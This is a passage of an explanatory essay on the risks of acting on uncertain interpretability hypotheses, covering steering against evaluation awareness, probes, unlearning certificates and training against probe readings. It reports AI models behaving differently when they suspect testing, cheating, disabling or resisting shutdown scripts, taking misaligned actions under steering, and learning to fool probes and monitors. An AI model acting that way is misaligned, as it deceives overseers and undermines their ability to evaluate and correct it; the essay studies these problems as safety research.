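Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the usual score for test awareness ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on how the prompts were framed. Noël criticises the method and doesn't claim that models fail to represent tests. His main experiments also used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters. His results support using many prompts, which Anthropic partly did for Opus 4.5 when it averaged several pairs into one of its directions.

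### What the experiment shows if the label is wrong

Even if the direction labeled "fake or suspicious content" turns out to represent general distrust, the rise in misaligned actions still shows that Sonnet 4.5's restraint in some scenarios depends on something that suppression removes. Auditors can read the steered answers to see how the model fails, and developers can look for the same failures elsewhere. The label doesn't have to be correct for this, but the experiment needs controls to rule out the possibility that steering simply damaged the model.

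The rate of misbehaviour is harder to use, because Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error, going as high as it could without making the answers incoherent. It did not set them to match the difference between a test and real use, and other strengths would probably have given other rates. A rate of 9% with one direction suppressed therefore does not mean that the model would misbehave 9% of the time in similar real situations.

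An accurate label for the direction matters most when the result is reassuring. A model might misbehave in 20% of real situations of some kind but never in a test it recognises. If intervening on the direction stopped the model from recognising a quarter of the tests, it would misbehave in 5% of all tests. If the intervention only stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, the rate would stay at 0%. Researchers would then see fewer mentions of testing and continued good behaviour, and might conclude that the model was safe.

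People tend to notice this kind of mistake in a product feature. When Anthropic steered a version of Claude towards the Golden Gate Bridge, users could see that it talked about the bridge, whatever the steered feature really represented. A safety test, however, estimates how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and researchers have no direct observation of that behaviour to compare with the steered answers. The result can influence whether a company releases the model and how closely the company monitors it.

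Researchers can check a label by training a model to respond to tests in a known way. In 2025 Hua and colleagues, whose prompts Anthropic reused for Opus 4.5, trained a model to write code in a different style when it recognised a test. Steering during tests made it write as it did in ordinary use. This supports the method in a case where the researchers know the right answer, but a coding style may be easier to switch off than whatever restrains a model from deleting evidence.

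### Harder tests in 2026

A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is now weaker evidence that suppression has worked. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a shift towards awareness that models don't put into words. It suggests that Anthropic contributed to this shift by accidentally training Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 on how their written reasoning looked. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into text. When the model refused to help a user buy enriched uranium, it discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons, while the tool's translations described a safety evaluation. These translations are interpretations, so they can also mislabel the activations.

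In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an AI judge with access to readings of the model's internals decided that evaluation awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the system card barely estimates whether awareness made those choices better or worse.

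The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned more broadly in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Monitors typically review a model's actions and written reasoning, and researchers who count mentions of testing depend on the same text. If a model suspects a test most of the time, researchers also have few answers given without suspicion to use for comparison. Anthropic had already met this difficulty with Sonnet 4.5 and analysed an earlier version because the finished model mentioned testing too often.

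Researchers can also study the effect of awareness by changing the prompt, which requires no hypothesis about directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when one added line told it that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The finding is tentative and comes from one environment. Unlike a steering direction, the added line has a known meaning, but it can only add awareness, not remove suspicion a model already has. Researchers therefore still have a reason to use steering, even though the labels on its directions are uncertain.

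More realistic tests would reduce the need for steering. However, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect and thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to run steering experiments themselves. They could then repeat a company's experiment with directions derived from other prompts and check whether its conclusion about safety still holds.

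## When acting on a false hypothesis is acceptable

Engineers design bridges with Newton's laws, although physicists know the laws are false. This is safe because physicists also know where the laws fail: at very high speeds, in very strong gravity and at the scale of atoms. People who steer or edit a neural network seldom know where their hypothesis fails, and often don't know that it is false. Interpretability researchers have disagreed since late 2025 about whether it is acceptable to act on such a hypothesis anyway, which is partly a philosophical question.

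### Using a theory without believing it

In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987), the philosopher William Wimsatt describes how scientists learn from models they know to be wrong. His main example comes from early genetics. Chromosomes sometimes cross over and swap segments, which separates genes that a parent would otherwise pass on together. J. B. S. Haldane's model of this process falsely assumed that crossovers happen independently of each other.

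Suppose genes A, B and C lie in that order on a chromosome, and that A and B separate in 10% of offspring, as do B and C. If the two separations are independent, both happen in 1% of offspring, and in those cases A and C end up together again. A and C should therefore separate in 10 + 10 − (2 × 1) = 18% of offspring. If breeders count 19.5%, both separations must have happened in only 0.25% of offspring, a quarter of the predicted rate. By comparing the model's prediction with the data, breeders can tell that one crossover makes another nearby less likely, and by how much.

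Researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 small in much the same way, when disabling the name movers hurt performance far less than it would have if nothing else had changed.

Wimsatt's condition is that people can trace the discrepancy to a particular assumption. This justifies using a false hypothesis in an experiment that could expose the error, but not publishing a model's weights because an unlearning hypothesis seemed to work, since nobody could undo the release if the hypothesis turned out to be wrong.

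Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a theory need only be empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true. A physicist can use a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Anyone with access to a network can read its activations but can't directly observe what they represent, so what an activation represents is the closest equivalent of an electron. On this view, researchers could use the hypothesis that a direction represents test awareness without believing it, as long as it correctly predicts what the model does.

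An empirically adequate hypothesis must also fit events that nobody has observed yet, so one that fits a hundred test scenarios but fails in ordinary use is not adequate. Under this standard, researchers don't have to believe in the mechanism, but they still have to consider every situation in which the model will run.

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation must show what would happen if things were different. He requires a causal claim to describe correctly how an outcome would change under some range of interventions, but not under every possible one. An intervention, in his sense, may affect the outcome only through the variable it targets. The patch along *v* in the three-unit network breaks this rule because it changed the output by switching on a dormant unit.

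Woodward's account suits engineers best, because it allows a hypothesis to be wrong about anything that doesn't change the answer to the engineer's question. For example, the matrix account of group multiplication was a sound guide to removing whole subspaces, but not to picking out the few neurons that handle one coset. Whether a false hypothesis is acceptable therefore depends on the planned intervention, and success with a coarse intervention is poor evidence that the same hypothesis will work for a finer one.

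### Judging hypotheses by results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, takes a position close to van Fraassen's. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks but was disappointed by the field's progress. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a goal about future ones. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the real goal.

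The team's best argument is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given reconstruction error implied about an SAE's usefulness. A wrong idea can survive for years if people judge it only by measures derived from it. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. SAEs did turn out to be good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

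The team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. It believes networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that researchers may be able to ignore or put limits on. Its main example is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, which had a clear effect although the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model.

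Sometimes the useful hypothesis doesn't concern the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a list of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

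One danger of this approach is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. The team imagines a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, describes this risk as present throughout the framework, because the harder people optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal.

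Google DeepMind proposes continually checking whether the proxy still tracks the goal, and replacing the proxy if it doesn't. This requires some independent evidence about the goal, which is scarce for evaluation awareness.

### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the older aim in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares shallow methods to fixing software by toggling settings until it works. Someone who does this can't tell which changes would break the fix, because they don't know what caused the problem. Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to future AI, which will probably look very different from current models.

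The shutdown experiment illustrates his worry. The added instruction worked every time on Gemini, but Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. Google DeepMind speculates that models specialised in coding may seek out anything that resembles a coding puzzle, but it can't investigate this because the models are closed.

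Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks provide feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with ones simulated from the explanation, and they can test a circuit with causal scrubbing. His team recently trained models with very few connections. About six channels and neurons in these models explained behaviours roughly as complex as the one explained by the indirect-object circuit, which contains 1,664 channels (26 attention heads of 64 channels each). The sparse models' circuits also passed a slightly stricter faithfulness test, in which the team set the rest of the network to its average values over all the training text instead of over the task's own prompts.

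These are new models built to be simple, so their circuits don't show that existing models contain equally simple ones, though Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, but a sceptic could conclude that the goal is out of reach.

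One reader of Gao's essay argued that a person can't hold in mind everything a large model has learned. The reader also argued that looking up only the details relevant to one question isn't enough, because to be certain of the answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that could overturn it. Self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make it hard to do this even approximately. On this view, someone who settles for reasonably robust answers instead of certainty is doing much the same thing as the pragmatists.

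Another reader replied that pragmatic methods all have the same limit. They find a signal inside the model and then optimise against it, which rewards the model for hiding whatever the signal detects. A deeper understanding might withstand more of this pressure and would help people correct the underlying cause. This reader accepts that the work could take ten years and a lot of AI labour, and so argues for keeping part of the field on it.

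Neither camp has answered a mathematician's question about whether a network might have a good explanation for each region of its inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. If so, a hypothesis could be true of the prompts a team studied and false of others, and anyone who acted on it would need to know which region a new prompt belongs to.

### Usefulness without understanding

Other critics object that the pragmatic approach mistakes usefulness for understanding. An intervention can work without anyone learning how the model works, but in practice measurable success tends to decide which research continues. Researchers may drop a study that reveals real structure because a well-written prompt gets better results. They may also keep using a tool that describes a model's activations in plain language because it catches bad behaviour, even if some of the thoughts it describes were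 never in the activations.

Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind also concedes part of the criticism by classifying the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as using a model's internals for control, not for understanding. This is a sensible way to describe an intervention based on a doubtful hypothesis, because it lets researchers claim the effect without claiming to know the mechanism.

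A reader of the team's post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. The team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability research actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. Both camps might accept this criterion. They rate research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests the action's value. Research that scores low on both can still be worthwhile as groundwork. They admit that the field often falls short. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer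 who complained of too little actionability.

For interventions on a model, Orgad and colleagues ask whether a method beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, whether the identified components really cause the behaviour, whether the insight holds in other settings, and whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. The comparison with ordinary alternatives tests the method, not the hypothesis behind it. For example, they list model editing among their successes, and ROME did beat simple fine-tuning at leaving similar subjects unchanged. ROME is on their list for the insight that MLPs can act as lookup tables. The claim about where each fact is stored added little, because tracing a fact hardly helped engineers choose a layer to edit, and only a comparison with other layers could show this.

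An incomplete hypothesis can also be useful outside the setting in which it was developed. Orgad and colleagues say induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, by revealing a mechanism that earlier models of Mamba's type lacked. The simple account of induction heads had done badly under causal scrubbing, but that didn't matter to Mamba's designers, who needed a mechanism worth building rather than a complete description of an existing one.

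Effort has shifted towards the pragmatists. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year has turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted.

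These reasons make interpretability more urgent, but they also make a false hypothesis more harmful. When a model's written reasoning is informative, investigators can compare it with their reading of the activations. If the model writes down less of its reasoning, they lose that check and depend more on the activations.

The trend has continued despite news from ambitious interpretability research. When Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons are already interpretable, some people outside the field declared the problem nearly solved. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Gao, were much less excited.

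### A near-perfect probe and few corrections

A hypothesis about what a model represents can also be largely right and still give little help in changing the model's behaviour. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in medical triage, using 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that a random hazardous case would score higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time.

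If the model already represents the danger, strengthening that representation should correct its answers. The team tried several ways to do this, including one on Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through thousands of named concepts. A correction is a hazard that the model missed before the intervention and flags after it, and a loss is the reverse.

| Intervention | Corrected | Lost | Random control |
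|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Setting 20 SAE features to their average in flagged hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Patching along a correction direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Steering from missed towards flagged hazards, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
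| Steering from missed towards flagged hazards, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

The most successful intervention corrected 24% of the missed hazards. The team ran out of computing time before running its random control, but at strength 5 a random direction did more harm than good, while the chosen direction had a net gain of 10 cases. The chosen direction therefore probably contributed something. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, switching the hazard concepts off worked best of the settings tested, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis implies, and random concepts did about as well.

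Basu and colleagues conclude that models can know much more than they act on. The size of the gap is doubtful for several reasons:

- The 98.2% and the 45% measure different things. The AUROC describes how well the probe ranks cases, while the model had to commit to an answer on each one.
- The team identified flagged hazards by searching the answers for keywords. A better search raised the model's score from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were probably not missed. Some apparent corrections could likewise be changes of wording.
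- One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only which set a case came from would get an AUROC of about 0.83, so part of the probe's success may have nothing to do with medical danger.
- The SAE test was weak. On average 1,455 features were active on each token, which is far from sparse, and even random features changed none of the results.

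The study therefore doesn't prove that steering can't correct such errors, but it does show that an accurate probe is a poor guide to how well steering will work. This agrees with the experiments on arithmetic signs described in the opening section. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This requires a weaker hypothesis, because a monitor works as long as the probe's readings track danger, even if the model never uses that information. But the monitor would first have to pass a test on real messages alone, and the study's real messages included only 12 hazards.

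### Stating the assumptions

People who act on a hypothesis that is safe only under certain conditions need to know those conditions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that every study making a causal claim about a network should list the assumptions behind it. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where researchers state what must be true for their data to support a causal conclusion. This has not ended disputes in that field, but it lets critics see which assumptions to challenge.

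Lin and Liu name three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour. The three-unit network passes every swap test but violates the second assumption. Lin and Liu summarize this as "validation is not identification", meaning that a successful test is evidence about the mechanism only to the extent that the assumptions linking the two hold.

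Their proposal has five parts. Authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one;
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would follow if the key assumptions failed.

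To show the need for this, they audited ten well-known papers and found no section on such assumptions in any of them. Six discussed the subject in part, and four didn't discuss it at all. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and found no such section there either. The larger audit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section. The coders also agreed only modestly on whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

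A missing section doesn't mean that nobody tested the assumptions. According to the audit, the 2022 study of the indirect-object circuit included no test that could have refuted its claim. But the study searched for the sets of heads that would most damage its claim of completeness, and reported a large failure. It didn't explain what that failure implied for someone who planned to use the circuit.

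Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from routine ones. For interventions, the most useful entry would be a description of what happens if an assumption is false. For example, if a patch may have worked through a dormant route, an engineer should expect other parts of the network to keep using the old value.

### Predicting the result first

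Researchers have more reason to trust a hypothesis if they use it to predict a result before they intervene. Google DeepMind recommends predicting the model's behaviour as the simplest proxy task for any claim about a mechanism. For example, predicting that steering will make a model blackmail more often is a better test than stating that a feature looks meaningful and has a causal effect.

How much a correct prediction shows depends on how likely the result was anyway. Suppose researchers give a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and the edit it suggests would work 95% of the time if it is true. If the edit would work 90% of the time even if the hypothesis were false, a success raises its probability to only

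*0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51*

If a hypothesis is initially as likely to be true as false, and an edit based on it would work 95% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, a successful edit raises the probability that it is true to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.90. A success is weaker evidence when the edit would often work even if the hypothesis were false. ROME resembles this second case, because its edits succeeded at almost every layer. A control comparison estimates how often an edit would work if the hypothesis were false, so testing a prediction without a control leaves out one of the two success rates needed for the calculation.

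A successful prediction is also weaker evidence if researchers searched for an intervention that would make it come true. Google DeepMind points out that there are many ways to find a direction that interferes with a model's tendency to say "I don't know". One of its projects found features that seemed to indicate whether a model recognised a person or place. Steering with them made models invent answers about unknown subjects or decline easy questions about known ones. This was persuasive because the researchers had found the features without looking at whether models declined questions.

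The same principle applies to evaluation awareness. Researchers can reasonably tune a direction until it stops the model from recognising tests, but it would be a mistake to tune it until the model misbehaves, because they want to measure the rate of misbehaviour. Many directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so a team that searched for the most alarming result could bias its estimate. Google DeepMind doubts that the direction itself contained concepts related to misalignment, but considers it important to check.

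A more elaborate prediction concerned reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length. Researchers noticed that these models differ from their predecessors mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and reconsider an earlier step. They guessed that the older model could already reconsider its work but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the older model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to identify when to reconsider. At those points, a steering vector made the older model do so. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Applying the vector the same number of times at random points would show how much of the recovery depended on timing.

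### What a certificate can cover

Tests and predictions cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, so testing outputs alone can't guarantee that unlearning has removed every way of eliciting the unwanted knowledge. This matters because one remaining way may be enough to cause harm.

Suppose a tester gives a model, M, any finite number of prompts, and M never reveals the hazardous knowledge. A second model, M′, could give the same answers to all of those prompts but reveal the knowledge in response to one the tester didn't try. The tester has seen nothing that distinguishes the two, so any rule that certifies M must also certify M′. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both models give the same answers at every step.

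A model with a limited prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, but far too many to try in practice. Qwen 2.5 has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, which allows about 8 × 10²⁵ prompts of only five tokens.

Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If *n* randomly drawn prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or one in a thousand for 3,000 prompts. But this bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, and someone who wants the hazardous knowledge will search for prompts that cause failures.

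A certified edit relies on calculations from the weights instead. Suppose engineers can prove that an edit changes one layer's output by at most 0.01 for every input in a declared set, and that the later layers can magnify that change at most 50 times. Then no logit can move by more than 0.5 on those inputs. The edit therefore cannot have the side effect of changing the model's top answer on any of those inputs where that answer's logit led all others by more than 1.

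This proof doesn't depend on why that layer was chosen, so the certificate is valid even if the edit was based on a false hypothesis. When a proof does rely on an explanation of the network, a poor explanation can make the guarantee too weak to be useful, as happened when Wu and colleagues used the coset account.

Strong guarantees are also difficult for large models because a change can grow at every layer. If the best available proof allows each of 30 later layers to double a change, the total could be about a billion times the original, which exceeds any realistic margin. Engineers can use tighter calculations or restrict the set of inputs, but a guarantee for fewer inputs covers less of what users might type.

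Certifying removal is harder than certifying a lack of side effects. The engineers would have to prove that no input in the declared set leads to the hazardous answer, even by routes outside their hypothesis. The proof would apply only to those weights, and anyone who downloads the model can change them by training it further. Deeb and Roger's relearning tests show that such training can restore information that seemed to have been removed. A useful certificate for an openly released model would therefore need to cover a stated amount of retraining as well as a stated range of prompts.

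### Training on a probe's readings

Until recently, researchers mostly used probes to observe a model or to guide a change they would then check. In November 2026 Goodfire used probes as a training signal, so that the model learns, in part, to produce or avoid what the probe detects. This use depends much more on the hypothesis that the probe measures what it is labeled as measuring, because training also rewards the model for exploiting the probe's errors.

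A small calculation shows how an apparently good probe can mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers, *a* for honesty and *b* for a confident tone, and a probe for honesty has learned the score

*score = 0.8a + 0.6b*

The probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with true honesty, so it looks reliable. Training changes *a* and *b* to raise the score, but each change has a cost. If honesty is four times as costly to change as tone, training looks for the highest value of

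*0.8a + 0.6b − ½(4a² + b²)*

The best choice is *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6. With these values, honesty adds 0.16 to the score and tone adds 0.36, so more than two thirds of the apparent gain in honesty comes from a more confident tone. The proportion depends on what is easiest for the model to change, which researchers can't learn from the probe's accuracy before training.

In the ROME and Othello-GPT edits, gradient descent compensated for a false hypothesis. But ROME optimized directly for the new answer, and in Othello-GPT the model's weights stayed fixed and the legal moves provided a separate check on the probe. A model trained to satisfy a probe can learn new ways to do so, including ways that didn't exist when researchers measured the probe's accuracy.

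The reader who defended ambitious interpretability in response to Gao noted that people can slow the exploitation of a signal's errors by using the signal to compare methods instead of training directly against it. If the signal is a probe, choosing the best of ten finished models provides at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about it. Training can use the probe's score at every step, often with its exact gradient, which creates far more opportunity to exploit the probe's errors.

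A second probe that isn't used in training would provide some warning. If the model's scores improve steadily on the training probe but not on the second, the model has probably learned to exploit the first. This works less well if both probes were trained on the same examples, since they may share the same mistake about tone. Tests of the behaviour itself, such as whether the model's factual claims are true, don't depend on either probe.

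Researchers can also use a hypothesis about a concept during training without basing the reward on a probe, so the model is not rewarded for fooling one. In a project that Google DeepMind supervised, researchers removed the activation directions for unwanted concepts while fine-tuning a model, which helped to prevent emergent misalignment without changing the training data. If the directions are wrong or incomplete, the model can still learn the unwanted behaviour through representations that were not removed, so developers have to test how it behaves with the directions restored.
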